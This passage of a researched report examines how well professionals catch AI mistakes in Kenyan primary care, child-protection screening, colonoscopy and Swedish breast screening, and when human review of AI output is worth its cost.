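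These results can be reconciled because errors on the physicians' scale are common and treatment failures are rare. The 2025 figures imply a treatment error in roughly 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. But treatment failed for only about one in fifty trial patients, so most such errors cannot have led to a failure within two weeks. For example, prescribing an antibiotic for an ordinary cold counts as a serious error, even though the cold gets better anyway.

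With so few failures, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 per cent to 1. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so the clinicians in the trial also had less reason to respond to warnings. The six physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28 per cent.

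The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended. Some clinicians in the comparison group may already have used the tool and learned from it, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. By July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on the company's own test of health questions. A better model would probably miss less and raise fewer false alarms, but it might not help patients much if clinicians responded to its warnings in the same way. The advice in the trial was already mostly sound, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. Most likely, AI Consult improves notes and some decisions, and any benefit to patients within two weeks is small.

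### Who answered for the care

Clinicians in the trial "retained responsibility for all diagnosis, prescribing and referral decisions", according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. They also made every final decision in the 2025 study. Patients did not see the tool. Trial patients learned when they gave consent that AI software would assist the clinician, while the 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form.

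A mother can't ask why the clinician overrode a red warning unless the clinician or Penda tells her that it appeared. She also can't count on Kenya's medical device regulator to have checked the product, because the regulator had decided that it was outside its remit.

Holding the clinician fully responsible also ignores what Penda controls. Penda decides what triggers a red warning and who sees it, and its database keeps the warnings alongside the final notes. This mattered in two deaths during the 2025 study. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software produced several red warnings about the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the comparison group and could not see them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Red warnings recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing, but in the first weeks red warnings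 did not reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues report that both deaths were potentially preventable with correct use of the tool.

It would be unfair to blame either clinician for ignoring a warning that may never have appeared. Hiding the warnings from a comparison group was defensible, since nobody yet knew whether they helped, and a control group normally goes without whatever is being tested. But Penda's system held a warning about a particular patient, which is different from having no warning. A doctor could have monitored the hidden warnings for immediate danger, though this would have made the comparison less clean. In the infant's case, the unreliable display was a system fault that the clinician couldn't control.

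Once Penda began scoring clinicians individually, its managers also knew who habitually left warnings unresolved. By Thompson's test, they would share responsibility if one of those clinicians later harmed a patient in a way the software had warned about.

### When the clinician ignores a correct warning

Suppose the infant's clinician had seen the warning, clicked to acknowledge it and sent the child home. The software could then take no further action, warn her again or alert a supervisor.

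Any rule for this case will also apply when the warning is wrong, because the software cannot independently check whether it is right. One Penda clinician complained that prescribing injections drew a red warning even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46 per cent of the visits that ended with an unresolved red warning about the diagnosis. They also judged that about 4 per cent of the red warnings in the trial contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. Pressing a clinician harder therefore risks automation bias, because she may give in to a bad warning to make it go away.

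Hospitals have rules for staff who think a colleague is making a dangerous mistake. A common one is the two-challenge rule from TeamSTEPPS, a US government training programme for healthcare teams. A nurse who sees a doctor about to give the wrong dose says so, and repeats the warning if she gets no proper answer. If that fails too, she goes to someone more senior. AI Consult has no equivalent of going to someone more senior.

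The best argument for stopping after one warning is that the clinician has examined the child and the software has only her notes. She may have a good reason that she has not typed. Stopping also keeps one person clearly in charge and saves her attention for the next warning. But a click on the pop-up doesn't prove that she read it. In the trial, clinicians completely ignored almost a quarter of red warnings, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so some warnings probably go unread.

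Repeating the warning would catch some of those. AI Consult already does this to a degree, since it runs again as the clinician fills in later parts of the record. But repeated warnings can cause alert fatigue, which Penda had already seen in testing. A repeated message also gives the clinician no new reason to believe it.

When a nurse challenges a doctor a second time, she can respond to what the doctor said the first time. She also risks annoying someone senior, so the doctor has reason to think she means it. A repeated pop-up offers neither advantage, so if the software warns twice, the second warning should add something. It could show the infant's oxygen reading and require the clinician either to enter a new one or to give a reason for going on. Penda and the parents could later examine that reason. However, busy people type "noted" in such boxes, and a recorded override may count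 against the clinician in court, which could push her to comply against her own judgment.

The case for telling a supervisor is strongest when the patient is a sick infant, who cannot object and may not survive until the next visit. A supervisor has the authority to reopen the decision, which the software lacks. But Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, and even after coaching about 20 per cent ended with a red warning. Sending every one of those to a supervisor would mean some 200 a day, and the supervisors would soon have alert fatigue too. Clinicians who felt watched might also go back to writing their notes after the patient had left.

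A narrower rule looks feasible. In Agweyu and colleagues' review of the first version, physicians saw a life-threatening risk in the clinician's initial notes in 25 of 1,469 visits, or 1.7 per cent. At Penda's volume that would be about 17 visits a day, roughly one per clinic, and fewer if some clinicians corrected the problem after the first warning. The estimate is rough because clinicians had chosen to ask for advice in the visits reviewed, and the software would not flag exactly the same cases as the physicians.

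On this evidence, one warning is probably enough for most problems, and a second that the clinician must answer makes sense for serious ones. For an immediate threat to life, the software should alert a supervisor while the patient is still in the clinic. Neither study tested such a rule, and it would need a senior clinician on call at all hours because Penda's clinics stay open through the night.

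## Whether people catch the AI's mistakes: a trial with physicians and a fault in a child-protection score

Penda's clinicians usually received sound advice and often ignored it. When a professional is supposed to be the safeguard, following the software when it is wrong is more worrying than ignoring it when it is right. Researchers have measured how often professionals do this by planting errors in an AI's advice and, in one case, by reviewing records after real software had gone wrong.

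### Trained physicians and planted errors

An obvious remedy is to teach professionals how AI systems fail. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to word requests to them and how to judge their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, 44 of these physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they chose, a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly split them into two groups of 22. One group got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

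Three physicians marked the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

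Those averages understate the effect because they include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the second group correctly diagnosed only about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors, compared with about 90 per cent for the first group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which may partly explain why the second group still got most of the cases with errors right.

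So the course did not make these physicians reliable checkers. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group working without AI, so the trial does not show whether bad advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. No hospital would knowingly buy software that was wrong in half its cases. Rarer errors would do less damage but, as with Uber's test car, would be harder to notice.

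Training also has to overcome people's failure to notice when a machine has swayed them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which automation bias contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI help. In interviews, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A physician who has learned about automation bias in a course still has to recognise it in herself while she is working.

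If competent physicians with special training follow wrong recommendations this often, it is hard to say that a physician whose patient was harmed this way fell below the standard of care. A hospital that relies entirely on a doctor's review to make its software safe has a weaker defense, because its managers can learn from the same trial that doctors often miss the software's mistakes.

### Other experiments disagree about experts

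*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison with unaided work that the Pakistani trial lacked. In the study, 259 clinicians in nine US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once, and decided whether to treat each condition. On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right decision 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when they saw the AI's wrong prediction.

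Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

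In a large study of skin conditions by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI tool gave wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, summarises the study, which tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with a tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation cut lay people's accuracy by about 21 per cent, and medical students were more easily misled than experienced doctors.

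Very experienced radiologists read the mammograms well until the AI's suggestions went wrong, so being able to find the answer alone doesn't always protect experts from bad advice. It might have helped in the respiratory cases, which clinicians found hard even without AI. With the mammograms, the ten correct suggestions at the start may have mattered more, because they led the radiologists to trust the product. Clinicians normally come to trust a hospital's software in the same way, after it has been right for months.

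### A fault in Allegheny County's risk score

Experiments like these use invented or past cases, so a careless participant harms nobody. A fault in a child-protection score in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study professionals who received wrong output while making decisions about real children.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener decides whether each report warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches public records on everyone involved, including child-protection, criminal justice and behavioural health records. It estimates each child's chance of later being removed from home and of being reported again. The tool shows the screener the highest of these estimates as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal reaches 18,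 the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", though the screener can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

For a time, a fault made the tool's live database searches return zeros for certain items, as if the family had no history of that kind. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were more than 12 points too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made up to the end of 2017. Their data cover 11,802 reports on which the screener had a real choice.

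| Score on the screen | Score the tool should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| Mandatory screen-in | All such cases | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in | Below the mandatory level | 57% |

Screeners who saw the same middling score investigated about twice as often when that score was too low. Among children who should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated hardly varied with the score on the screen. The investigations also supported the screeners' decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the second row, compared with 15 per cent of those in the first row.

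The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored ones only in the top range, and they still investigated 57 per cent of the families that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. Missing an abused child is usually the more serious error, but a needless investigation frightens a family and takes time that another child may need.

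They had taken the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk families, up from 58 per cent, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

These figures warrant caution for two reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as right if the tool would have produced it from the correct data, but even that score is only a prediction. Some of the mismatches also arose simply because details such as the identity of the alleged abuser can change as a case develops.

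The figures also don't mean that the screeners discovered the fault. The tool showed them a score without the data behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have noticed the zeros if the tool had displayed that data. A screener who hears something alarming can send an investigator without finding out that the score is wrong. Her judgment protects that child, but the software keeps producing wrong scores until someone responsible for checking it finds the cause. The county and the tool's developers had that responsibility, and the county deserves credit for letting researchers publish what had happened.

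### What the screeners had and the physicians lacked

The screener had heard the call, which is probably the most important difference. A neighbour's account of a toddler left alone overnight was not in the databases, so the fault did not affect it. She could also open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had read them as zeros. The physicians in Pakistan had reference sources, but they knew the case only from a written description and had no patient to question or examine.

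The screeners had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and the physicians had likewise learned their field without AI. This suggests that experience without AI is not enough for professionals to catch its mistakes when they have no evidence of their own.

The advice also took different forms: a score of 12 gives the screener no argument to be persuaded by, whereas ChatGPT gave physicians a diagnosis in fluent prose. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that automation bias occurs mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to get right. With forecasts, such as whether a child will come to harm, people tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore the machine once they have seen it err. The county's errors came from missing data, while Qazi and colleagues wrote theirs to be clinically significant. Because the cases differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much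 each difference contributed.

A later trial supports the idea that people add most when they know things the software doesn't. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a similar score in another US county, where teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see the score for a random selection of the 4,681 cases. Children in those cases later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other cases, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not follow the score mechanically. Notes of their discussions suggest that it saved them effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed in the home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they could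 not test this directly because the law did not allow the software to decide.

The clinician treating the boy with seizures is more like a screener, because she can see how small he is. But she has to look up from the draft to use that information, and nothing on the approval screen prompts her to.

### The scores since then

In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County says it still uses the tool to support professional judgment. A later study, summarised in the county's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, found that screeners still treat the score with caution. It estimated that, among the cases investigated, the tool had narrowed the gap in removal rates between Black and white children from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

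Critics dispute that the tool is fair. WESA (2023) reported that several people filed civil rights complaints about it in the autumn of 2022 because they were concerned that it could reinforce bias against disabled people and others. In the spring of 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. According to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, the family's lawyers say that a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Only people are defendants in the case. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. If the caseworker did say this, they gave the score as the reason for removing a child, although the county presents it as an aid to the earlier decision about how to respond to a report.

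PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reported that in 2022 Oregon dropped a screening tool inspired by Allegheny's. Agencies from 21 states and localities attended a federal meeting on such tools in December 2025, but only four of the states had counties using them, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* Idaho has since introduced a statewide model, a North Carolina General Assembly document notes. Federal officials want wider use, and in May 2026 the federal health department offered states $6 million for predictive systems, StateScoop reported. Agencies that adopt these tools will soon have screeners who have never worked without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether such screeners would catch errors as well as the first users did.

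### Doctors who stop working without AI

There is evidence from colonoscopy that working with AI can weaken unaided performance. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced software that points out possible growths on the video, and from then on they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it.

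The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of them (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to exclude, because the study compares two periods and has no group of doctors who never used the software. The patients may have differed between the periods, and so may the workload. If about half of the later examinations used AI, the centres did around 1,300 in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find less. The random assignment makes it unlikely that the centres were saving the patients with visible problems for the software.

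Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have been as able as before but less attentive, having grown used to a box appearing around anything suspicious. The researchers suggest that people become less motivated and focused when they decide without AI. The distinction makes little difference to a patient, but it affects the remedy, because attention might return within days while a lost skill would need retraining. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established solution.

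A doctor will struggle to notice her own skills declining, because she never sees the growths she misses, but her hospital can compare her detection rate from one quarter to the next. If the hospital relies on those skills to supervise software that may erode them, tracking that rate seems a reasonable part of its duty.

### Recording one's own judgment first

People lean towards an answer they have already seen. In the study of skin conditions, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, according to Columbia DBMI. One design therefore has the professional commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. AI Consult in Kenya does a version of this, because the clinical officer writes her notes before any warning appears.

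In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the design on 19 veterinary radiologists who read 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image. The others entered their own findings first, then saw the AI's and could revise. Those who judged first took no longer. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds after seeing its findings. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

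This AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its findings straight away did marginally better overall than those who judged first, despite following some of its mistakes. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes another experiment, in which people who judged first were 65 per cent more likely to revise their answers than people who saw the AI's answer first. It found no significant difference in accuracy either. Related designs make people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Fogliato and colleagues note that in earlier experiments these designs reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but took more time. Clinicians may also not ask for the AI's answer, as Penda's first version showed.

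Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output probably does take extra time when the software writes drafts. A radiologist has to read the image anyway, so writing down her view first adds little, but a tutor who composes her own reply before seeing the AI's draft has already done the work the draft was meant to save. A shorter step, such as naming the pupil's mistake before seeing the draft, might keep much of the benefit, but it needs testing with tutors.

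### Reasons, planted errors and smaller caseloads

Many people recommend other designs, but few studies have measured their effects. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) surveyed existing reviews and found that they mostly recommend remedies without pulling together evidence on whether the remedies work.

Most systems make it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. Allegheny's rule did this deliberately: a screener needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the highest scores but not to follow them. Requiring a written reason for agreeing would instead make agreeing take more effort. The evidence for doing so is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their decisions. In a hiring experiment, *Check the box!* found that how thoroughly people verified an AI's preselection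 of applicants affected the quality of their decisions. Neither finding comes from care or teaching, and there appears to be no trial in either field of whether written reasons help or how long they take. If each reason took 20 seconds to write, 60 approvals a day would take 20 minutes.

A deployer could also plant known errors among the real drafts and see who catches them. Qazi and Dratsch did this to measure automation bias, so it clearly works as a test. None of their trials seems to have shown whether a steady supply of planted errors keeps clinicians or tutors alert. The deployer can easily control the added work, since one planted case for every 50 real ones adds about 2 per cent. A planted wrong dose could reach a real child, so the hospital would need to use invented patients or software that cancels the error on approval. The hospital would then know how often its reviewers catch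 mistakes. Hospitals that promise human review usually have no such figure to show a patient's family.

Limiting caseloads is the most intuitively appealing option, and the boy's clinician, with eleven patients waiting, would surely welcome it. Earlier research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on software. But there seem to be no trials that vary how many AI drafts a clinician or tutor supervises and count the errors she misses, so a regulator would have no good basis for choosing a limit of 20 drafts a day over 60. Limits would also be expensive, because halving each person's caseload means doubling the staff.

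### Withholding the answer when the AI is unsure

If wrong advice does harm, the software could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in the second half of their experiment. Some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. Others saw only the correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The clinicians had first ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not predict that the patient had the condition, and that they should decide for themselves.

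Withholding the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left more sick patients untreated than they did when working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that little was wrong, despite the box they had ticked. This is a bad trade-off for respiratory failure, where failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily. An earlier experiment on a conservation task, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), also found that telling people the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their performance.

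The test also favoured the design, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11 per cent of what they withheld was correct. Real software has to estimate when it is wrong, which requires calibrated confidence, meaning stated confidence that matches how often it is right. If it is confident in a wrong answer, it will show that answer. The design adds no step to the clinician's work, but she has to reason unaided about whatever the software leaves out. The experiment's main measures were accuracy and type of error, so they do not show how much time that takes. The experiment also did not involve teaching, where a pupil's tutor might take a withheld prediction as approval.

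How many of an AI's predictions to withhold depends on whether the AI or the person is better at the task. In a simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) found that suppressing doubtful predictions helped when the human was the better judge, and that showing all of them was preferable when the AI was. Medical Economics similarly reports that, in studies of people working with AI, having a person double-check the AI's work made the results worse where the AI alone outperformed people. As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and any design that simply makes professionals disagree with the AI more often will then cause some patients to be misdiagnosed.

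Disagreement is most useful when the professional can get information the software lacks, and a message could point her to it. "The model defers to you" didn't tell the clinicians in Jabbour's study what to look for. A request to weigh the boy with seizures would at least point his clinician to a fact she can get in a minute, but whether such a message would avoid the false reassurance is untested.

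## Breast screening: deciding which cases the software handles and which go to people

Professionals spend much of their checking time on output that turns out to be fine. One response is to use software to select which cases get more human attention. The best evidence on this approach comes from breast screening, where Swedish researchers tested it in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

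European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Many countries are short of radiologists. In the Swedish programme, radiologists find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women screened.

### One reader or two

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A random half had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual. For the rest, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether one radiologist read it or two. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports the results at each score for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

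| Score | Radiologists | What they see | Mammograms | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10, below the top 1% | Two | The score and marks | 2,385 | 72 |
| Top 1% | Two | The score, marks and an extra-high-risk flag | 490 | 136 |

The radiologist saw the score from the start but turned on the software's marks only after reading the image without them. In every case, a radiologist decided whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. For the top 1 per cent of scores, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist who was unsure could take the case to a meeting of two colleagues. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual, so a failure led to more human attention.

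Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the software's risk score, knowing it would bias them. They expected fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and fewer missed cancers on scans scored as high-risk. The danger is that a radiologist will look less carefully at a scan with a score of 3, and nobody will read the scan after her. In the trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

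### More cancers found with fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the other group. False alarms barely differed, at 772 and 765. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

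Screening also has to avoid giving women false reassurance. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a clear result and the next screening an interval cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group after two years and 93 in the other group. That is 12 per cent fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not produce over 20 per cent more interval cancers, and it succeeded.

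Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 73.8 per cent for screening without AI, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer (its specificity).

Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, though radiologists found no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers with the software than without it.

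The software may also help less with some cancers and some women. Radiologists using it found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 found without it. This could be chance, but Hernström and colleagues mention a smaller Spanish study with a similar pattern. Up to 35 per cent of the women in the target population have an immigrant background, but the trial did not record ethnicity, so it can't show whether the score works equally well for them.

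Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in breast screening, Lund University reports. In Germany, a non-randomized study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI screening and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

### Training software to defer

MASAI's rule is based only on the software's estimate of risk, not on how well radiologists read a particular kind of image. In a method called learning to defer, researchers train a system to predict when a human would do better than the software and to leave those cases to the human.

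*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives an ideal rule in which the software defers when the human is at least as likely as the software to be right about the case. Suppose the software estimates an 80 per cent chance that a scan is clear. It should defer if radiologists get 90 per cent of similar scans right, but keep the case if they get only 70 per cent right.

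CoDoC, a system from Google and its sister company DeepMind, applies this idea to medical images. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it learns from the diagnostic software's confidence that disease was present in each past case, the clinician's opinion, and the true result, established by a biopsy or later follow-up. CoDoC does not use the image itself. It works out how often the software and the clinicians were right at each level of confidence, and finds the range, usually in the middle, where the clinicians did better. When the software's confidence for a new patient is very low or very high, CoDoC uses the software's answer and no clinician reads the image. Otherwise clinicians read it as usual, without the software's help.

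In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested CoDoC on the past mammograms of 25,856 British women. Compared with the original double reading, it would have cut false alarms by 25 per cent while finding as many cancers, and reduced readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. For women over 70, the diagnostic software raised more false alarms than a radiologist. CoDoC deferred to radiologists more often for these women, even though age was not one of its inputs, but this recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

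Deferring to a person can't help if the person has little to add. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and it improved three of them. With the two most accurate programs, CoDoC gained almost nothing even when the researchers gave it the unfair advantage of training on the test cases, so no rule based on the software's confidence could have done much better.

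The work on CoDoC used historical records, and studies from 2026 show how much can change when a system chooses which cases people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up only about 3 per cent of the training images. When the systems could pass a tenth of all cases to people, they passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of that rare class. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort pictures of galaxies into two types. Participants who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than those who saw a more even mix, perhaps because they expected a balance and began to doubt correct answers. Radiologists expect most scans to be normal, so they may react differently, but a hospital can't assume that they will be as accurate on the cases a system selects as on the full mix.

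Radiologists also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Most deferral systems treat a radiologist as equally reliable all day, but Mou and colleagues built one that learns how her accuracy changes and sends her fewer cases when it drops. On chest X-rays, this raised a standard accuracy measure, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, from 0.79 to 0.84. However, the researchers simulated the radiologist and exaggerated her fatigue. A hospital using such a system would also have a running record of each radiologist's accuracy, which the researchers warn managers could use to monitor staff.

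Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. The AI alone was right 92.0 per cent of the time, and the ordinary method of learning to defer did no better. They then added a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, with about 38 per cent of cases going to a radiologist.

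That figure is for the best of about 40 versions, and the researchers had pooled several radiologists' answers into one. One version did equally well when given only the condition in question and no information about the image. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which conditions the AI reads better and which to leave to people, and a hospital could set that out in a simple written list.

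### When a check is worth its cost

Someone still has to decide how much checking to pay for. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a case and *H* the harm if an error reaches the patient, measured in the same currency. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong, and *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.

Without review, the average cost of errors per case is *p* × *H*. With review, it is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*, because the hospital pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when

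*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

The left-hand side is the harm that the reviewer prevents in an average case.

Suppose a review costs 20 and an error costs 10,000. If the reviewer catches half the errors, review is worth its cost when the AI is wrong in more than 0.4 per cent of cases, since 20 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.004. If she catches only a tenth, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. Trained physicians in the Pakistani trial often followed wrong advice, so a hospital should measure *d*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, rather than assume that it is high.

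We can estimate *p* × *d* roughly from MASAI. If a programme let the software clear all mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 on its own, it would miss the cancers that radiologists now find at those scores, about one in every 5,000 readings. Counting each missed cancer as 10,000 in harm, a reading prevents 2 in harm on average, well below its cost of 20. At scores of 8 and 9, radiologists find one cancer in every 212 readings, so each reading prevents about 47 in harm, which is more than it costs.

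These results depend heavily on the invented costs. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. If an hour of her time costs 150, each reading costs 3, and having her read the low-scoring scans is worthwhile once a missed cancer costs more than about 15,000. Many people would set that cost far higher, because a missed cancer can be fatal.

The programme therefore has to make a value judgment when it sets the threshold. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, note that it is unclear how to choose the score below which software rules out a mammogram. They propose a framework for comparing thresholds on measures that include the work each one saves.

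The simple rule also leaves out errors that the reviewer introduces. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, which prevents harm worth 50 per case. If she also changes one correct answer in 200 to a wrong one, and these errors are equally harmful, she causes harm worth almost 50 per case, and the review is no longer worth its cost. In screening, the errors reviewers introduce are mainly false alarms, which are less harmful than missed cancers but more common. Among the women with scores of 1 to 9 in Lång and colleagues' analysis, radiologists recalled 440 and found 36 cancers, or about 11 false alarms for each cancer.

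An average error rate can also hide harm to one group. Suppose the AI is wrong for 3 per cent of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and for 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The average is 0.39 per cent, just under the 0.4 per cent threshold, so under the rule the hospital would skip review. But for patients in the smaller group, each review would prevent an average of 150 in harm at a cost of 20. A hospital can apply the rule to each group separately, but only if it knows which groups the software makes more errors for. Even then, the rule only adds up costs, and fairness may require a check that costs more than the harm it prevents if the same people would otherwise bear most of the errors.

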